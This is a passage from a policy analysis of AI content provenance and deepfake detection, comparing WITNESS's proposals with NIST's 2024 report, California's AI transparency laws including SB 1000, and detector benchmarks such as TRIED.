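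Gregory also asked Congress for laws on privacy and sexual deepfakes, so he never presented marks as a substitute for other measures. There is little sign that technical work displaced legislation, and California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, relies on technical standards. According to Young and colleagues, the act requires large platforms, from January 2027, to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications and show users what it reveals. Legislators could hardly have written that requirement without such specifications.

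Legislators also expected too much of the technology. The law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as this is technically feasible. Young and colleagues think this is unachievable, because novices can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove invisible ones. Gregory's more modest standard would have been a better basis for the law.

Reality Defender's objection to voluntary compliance was sound at the time. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38% and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 8%. David Evan Harris, who helped write the California law, saw Indicator's second audit as confirmation that the companies' voluntary commitments could not be taken seriously. Bruna Martins dos Santos of WITNESS concluded that the industry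 still needed "a sectoral approach".

Compliance is no longer entirely voluntary. California's first set of duties took effect on 2 August 2026 for companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that violations carry significant civil penalties. New EU rules began to apply the same day. Both laws require companies to offer a public tool that can recognise their own AI content.

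Indicator and WITNESS checked 13 companies that month for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven did not appear to have a detection tool, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own generator. The legal requirement had not yet produced a working system, even for the comparatively easy task of recognising a company's own output.

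## What NIST published, and WITNESS's position after the order was revoked

NIST approved its final report on 18 November 2024, nine weeks before President Trump revoked the order. NIST shared WITNESS's view of the technology's limits but rarely recommended the rules WITNESS wanted. It limited the report to technical methods and largely left out regulation, education and market incentives, whereas several of WITNESS's requests were about who should be responsible for what.

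| WITNESS's request, February 2024 | NIST's position, November 2024 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Combine several methods | No technique is enough alone; a durable watermark and signed metadata can support each other | Agreed |
| Treat provenance as a signal, not as proof of truth | Provenance may support trust but does not guarantee it, and can sometimes reduce it | Agreed |
| Leave personal data out of provenance records | Records can expose people, who need control over their data; no rule against identifying data | Softened |
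| Keep provenance voluntary for media made without AI | The C2PA recommends opting in, but nobody can enforce this; no rule of NIST's own | Softened |
| Share responsibility along the pipeline | How creators and distributors should share the work of labelling is an open question | Left open |
| Give detection tools to those who most need them | Some detection methods suit analysts, including those in civil society; no plan to provide them | Mostly left out |
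| Consult affected communities on standards | Developers could share test results with civil society and users; no role in writing standards | Mostly left out |

### Where NIST and WITNESS differed

NIST discussed privacy in more technical detail than WITNESS had. It warned that people may not know a tool is recording metadata, and that the resulting leaks could, in extreme cases, enable human rights abuses. It also warned that durable invisible watermarks make personal data harder to control, and that if a record links to a web address for more information, someone could track which viewers check the file.

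But NIST did not adopt WITNESS's rule that a record should show how a piece of media was made, not who made it. It listed the author and location among the details that metadata may contain, and left it to further research to determine which details are useful. Its discussion of metadata privacy covers careless and malicious toolmakers but not governments that demand identifying data, the subject of WITNESS's third condition.

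The report also raises a difficulty for WITNESS's rule. A person or a tool can sign a record, and a tool's signature keeps the person's name out of it. But a camera that works offline has to store its own signing key, which NIST warned could make the key easier to steal. A forger with the key could sign fakes as genuine photographs, so anonymous signing depends on how well manufacturers protect their keys.

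NIST compared a signature to a notary's stamp, which shows that someone attested to a record but not that the record is accurate. It cited research in which people trusted honest media less when its provenance information was marked as incomplete or false than when they saw none. But it wrote that if provenance data becomes widespread, its absence "could also become a signal". WITNESS feared that treating missing data as a signal would discredit citizen journalists. NIST recognised that eyewitnesses and freelancers are less likely to have the necessary tools, but it treated this as a problem for the news organisations that use their material.

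NIST divided the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption, and noted that most of its measures address creation and consumption. It said least about publication, the stage where many marks disappear and social networks strip records.

### Whether WITNESS influenced the report

NIST again credited the responses to its request for information in general terms, but the report's bibliography lists nothing by WITNESS. It does list the C2PA's assessment of possible harms, which WITNESS took part in, so some of WITNESS's concerns may have reached NIST that way. NIST was fairly critical of that assessment, observing that the C2PA had evaluated itself and had looked only for harms, not at whether the system delivers its intended benefits. It suggested further threat evaluations.

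Other groups made overlapping points about the April draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a digital rights group, praised NIST for recognising that none of the techniques is a comprehensive solution, so this view was already in the draft and WITNESS was not alone in holding it. In *WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance*, the World Privacy Forum called the omission of biometric data from the work on metadata an oversight. NIST's final discussion of metadata privacy still does not mention biometric data. The Partnership on AI also commented, and NIST used its case studies from OpenAI, the BBC and Adobe, while warning that they were self-reported. NIST concluded, among other things, that introducing provenance tools to trusted users first may limit the risks. If those users are established broadcasters, citizen journalists would fall further behind.

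### What the revocation stopped

NIST finished the report so late that the guidance on tools would not have been due until mid-May 2025. Neither that guidance nor the guidance to agencies seems to have appeared before the revocation. The procurement step depended on them, so the government lost its plan for authenticating its own content.

The report never imposed any duties, so the revocation did not change any. NIST still hosts it as a technical reference, but officials are no longer under an order to turn it into guidance.

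The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed the narrower problem of faked evidence in court. It recommended that NIST consider developing its Guardians of Forensic Evidence programme, which evaluates deepfake detection, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. This overlaps with WITNESS's interest in testing detectors, but a court can wait for an expert and may be able to obtain the original file, while a fact-checker may have only a compressed copy and a few hours.

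### The case against accuracy alone

WITNESS had by then made its own proposal on how to measure whether tools for reducing the risks of synthetic content work, in its *Response to NIST’s AI Standards “Zero Drafts” Pilot Project* (2025). In that project, NIST collects outside views, writes early versions of AI standards and passes them to standards organisations. WITNESS argued that detectors should not be judged on technical performance alone, because a tool can score well in a laboratory and still fail on the files, languages and users that matter most.

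Suppose a tool judges 1,000 clips, 800 in English and 200 in Khmer. If it is right about 95% of the English clips and 70% of the Khmer ones, its overall accuracy is 90%. A Cambodian fact-checker who relies on that figure would expect errors on 10% of Khmer clips but get them on 30%. This is why WITNESS wanted standards bodies to require fairness audits and representative test data.

NIST had already made part of this argument in the 2024 report. It wrote that test data should reflect the languages, accents, clothing and compression that a detector will encounter in use, and that mainstream tests cover reliability, safety and security, but not fairness, privacy, explainability or accountability. WITNESS was asking NIST to turn these observations into requirements.

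Its model was the Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection (TRIED) benchmark, which anlen and Wojciak (2025) had published the month before. TRIED has six parts, and WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* illustrates most of them with cases from its Rapid Response Force.

| Part | What a good detector does | Experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world conditions | Copes with compressed, noisy and low-quality files | Experts could not reach a conclusion about a leaked Nigerian conversation with background music |
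| Transparency and explainability | Gives results that non-specialists can interpret, and states its limits | Fact-checkers often struggled to interpret confidence scores |
| Accessibility | Suits its users' languages, skills, budgets and internet connections | Public tools gave conflicting results on an image of Mexico's president with the drug trafficker El Chapo |
| Fairness | Works for different languages, regions and groups of people | Experts warned that compression and darker skin might mislead tools on a video of a former president of Ghana |
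| Durability | Receives regular updates and new tests | Some teams updated their models after noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria |
| Fit with other checks | Contributes evidence to a wider investigation | Tools disagreed about a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier supposedly giving a Nazi salute |

WITNESS also asked for minimum effectiveness requirements that account for poor media quality, different languages and barriers to use. It did not propose a figure for any of these, or say how large a gap between languages would fail a fairness audit. Someone would have to settle both before a laboratory could apply the standard. The standard would also be voluntary unless a law or a buyer required it.

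NIST had listed synthetic content as a possible subject for the project, but its first two outlines, published in 2025, covered testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. It does not seem to have published an outline on synthetic content. A general testing standard could still help with detectors, since they are AI systems too.

### What TRIED rests on

In the conference version of *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak say they examined the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and interviewed the fact-checkers who sent them and the experts who analysed them. According to the overview, some of the most advanced tools failed to give reliable results in 36% of the cases, and experts turned to other methods, such as examining metadata or related accounts, in 33%.

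WITNESS does not state the total number of cases, but its percentages fit a total of 36. That would mean the tools failed in 13 cases, and the material consisted of 23 audio recordings, 11 videos and two images. (Two of the published percentages are a point lower than these counts give, probably so that each set adds up to 100%.) Fact-checkers send the Force material that they cannot resolve themselves, so the failure rate reflects difficult cases and is weak evidence of how often detectors fail in general. Even if the 36 cases were a random sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from roughly 22% to 52%.

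The cases are more useful for showing why tools fail. Experts who examined a suspected walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war found that radio conversations often have a different frequency from the audio developers use to train detectors. A developer could act on that finding even if it came from a single case.

Larger tests published since then support WITNESS's premise about real-world conditions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or edited images from news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for *WildAIGC-Bench*, along with 638 genuine photographs. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. Cropping helped most of the specialised visual detectors find fakes but made most general-purpose AI models worse at it, so a simple edit can change which tool is the better choice.

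The results are worse for convincing videos. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* (2026) includes 633 AI videos that five human reviewers all judged to be real. No type of detector was reliable on these videos, which are the kind journalists would most want a second opinion on.

These tests measure performance on realistic material, which is only the first part of TRIED. WITNESS has also helped build a technical test, the MNW benchmark, a dataset of more than 50,000 images, videos and audio files. Gregory and three WITNESS colleagues co-wrote the paper that presents it, *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025). TRIED is a checklist of questions, and two assessors could answer them differently for the same tool. It also doesn't measure whether journalists reach better conclusions with a tool than without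 one. An experiment could test this by giving the same suspicious clips to two groups of fact-checkers, only one of which has the tool.

### From federal guidance to state law

With the federal order gone, state laws became more important to WITNESS's aims. In 2025 it opposed a proposal in Congress to freeze state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the proposal from a budget bill. A year later WITNESS backed a binding state law, California's SB 1000, which amends the AI Transparency Act of 2024.

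SB 1000 removes the threshold of a million monthly users, so the duties apply to any company that offers a publicly accessible image, video or audio generator in California. Where technically feasible, the company must put a hidden disclosure in what its system creates or alters, but it no longer has to offer users a visible label. The bill passed the Senate by 33 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

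In a letter of 17 August, signed by Jacobo Castellanos and Bruna Santos, WITNESS (2026) supported the bill but asked for an amendment. The bill exempts "minor modifications", such as cropping and resizing, from the duty to add a disclosure. But cropping breaks an existing C2PA signature, and WITNESS had found that this was one of the most common ways provenance is lost on major platforms. WITNESS wanted a company's AI system to create an updated disclosure after such an edit, with a link to the original.

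WITNESS also asked legislators to keep a rule requiring companies to end the licence of anyone who modifies their system to remove the disclosures. GitHub, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs had objected that the rule was incompatible with open-source licensing. WITNESS sided with the Software Freedom Conservancy, which argued that none of the systems the bill would cover is truly open source, and that established open-source licences can accommodate such obligations.

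The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once. The text published by CalMatters (2026) does not include WITNESS's amendment. It lets a company that learns of a violation choose between ending the licence and notifying the licensee within 72 hours. A notified licensee has 96 hours to report that it has fixed the system or stopped using it. If it does neither, the company must inform the state's Attorney General. Companies do not have to look for violations, so the rule will do little about people who modify a downloaded model anonymously.

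### Whether WITNESS changed its position

WITNESS had become less cautious about how broadly requirements should apply. In February 2024 it accepted compulsory signed metadata "in certain cases", and Gregory and Vazquez Llorente had warned against blanket requirements. SB 1000, by contrast, covers nearly all images, video and audio from public generators, whether or not they could deceive anyone.

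In other respects the law fits what WITNESS had asked for. It places the duty to disclose on the company behind the AI system, as Gregory and Vazquez Llorente had proposed. The required details include the system's name and version and the date and time, all of which WITNESS had considered useful or potentially useful. The public tool for reading disclosures must not reveal personal information unless the person concerned expressly consents. The licence rule also addresses a concern WITNESS raised in 2024 about how to hold people accountable when they alter open-source models.

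The law also requires a unique identifier, which was not on WITNESS's list of useful details. The identifier makes it even easier for a company that keeps logs to match a file to an account. In its letter, WITNESS did not object to the identifier or to the requirement for near-permanent disclosures, although it had earlier argued against records that nobody can alter.

WITNESS's amendment reflected a shift in its priorities for files that mix camera footage and AI. In 2024 it had left such files for further study. By 2026 it preferred to preserve the AI disclosure, even if that meant recording an edit to someone's footage. If the woman who filmed a police charge and added an AI-generated translation then cropped the video with the same company's AI system, the amendment would have required a new entry recording the crop. That is a reasonable choice if the entry records only that someone cropped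 the video. But a crop isn't necessarily trivial, since NIST had pointed out that cropping can change what an image means.

WITNESS remained cautious about recording identity. In 2026 it published a report on privacy risks in the C2PA, and that October it joined the organisation Digital Medusa in urging the European Commission not to use the C2PA's standard for managing copyright. In its summary of the submission, WITNESS warns of risks to creators' privacy, anonymity and safety. Copyright management usually requires knowing who owns a work, so using the standard for this purpose would push it towards recording the "who" that WITNESS has tried to keep out.
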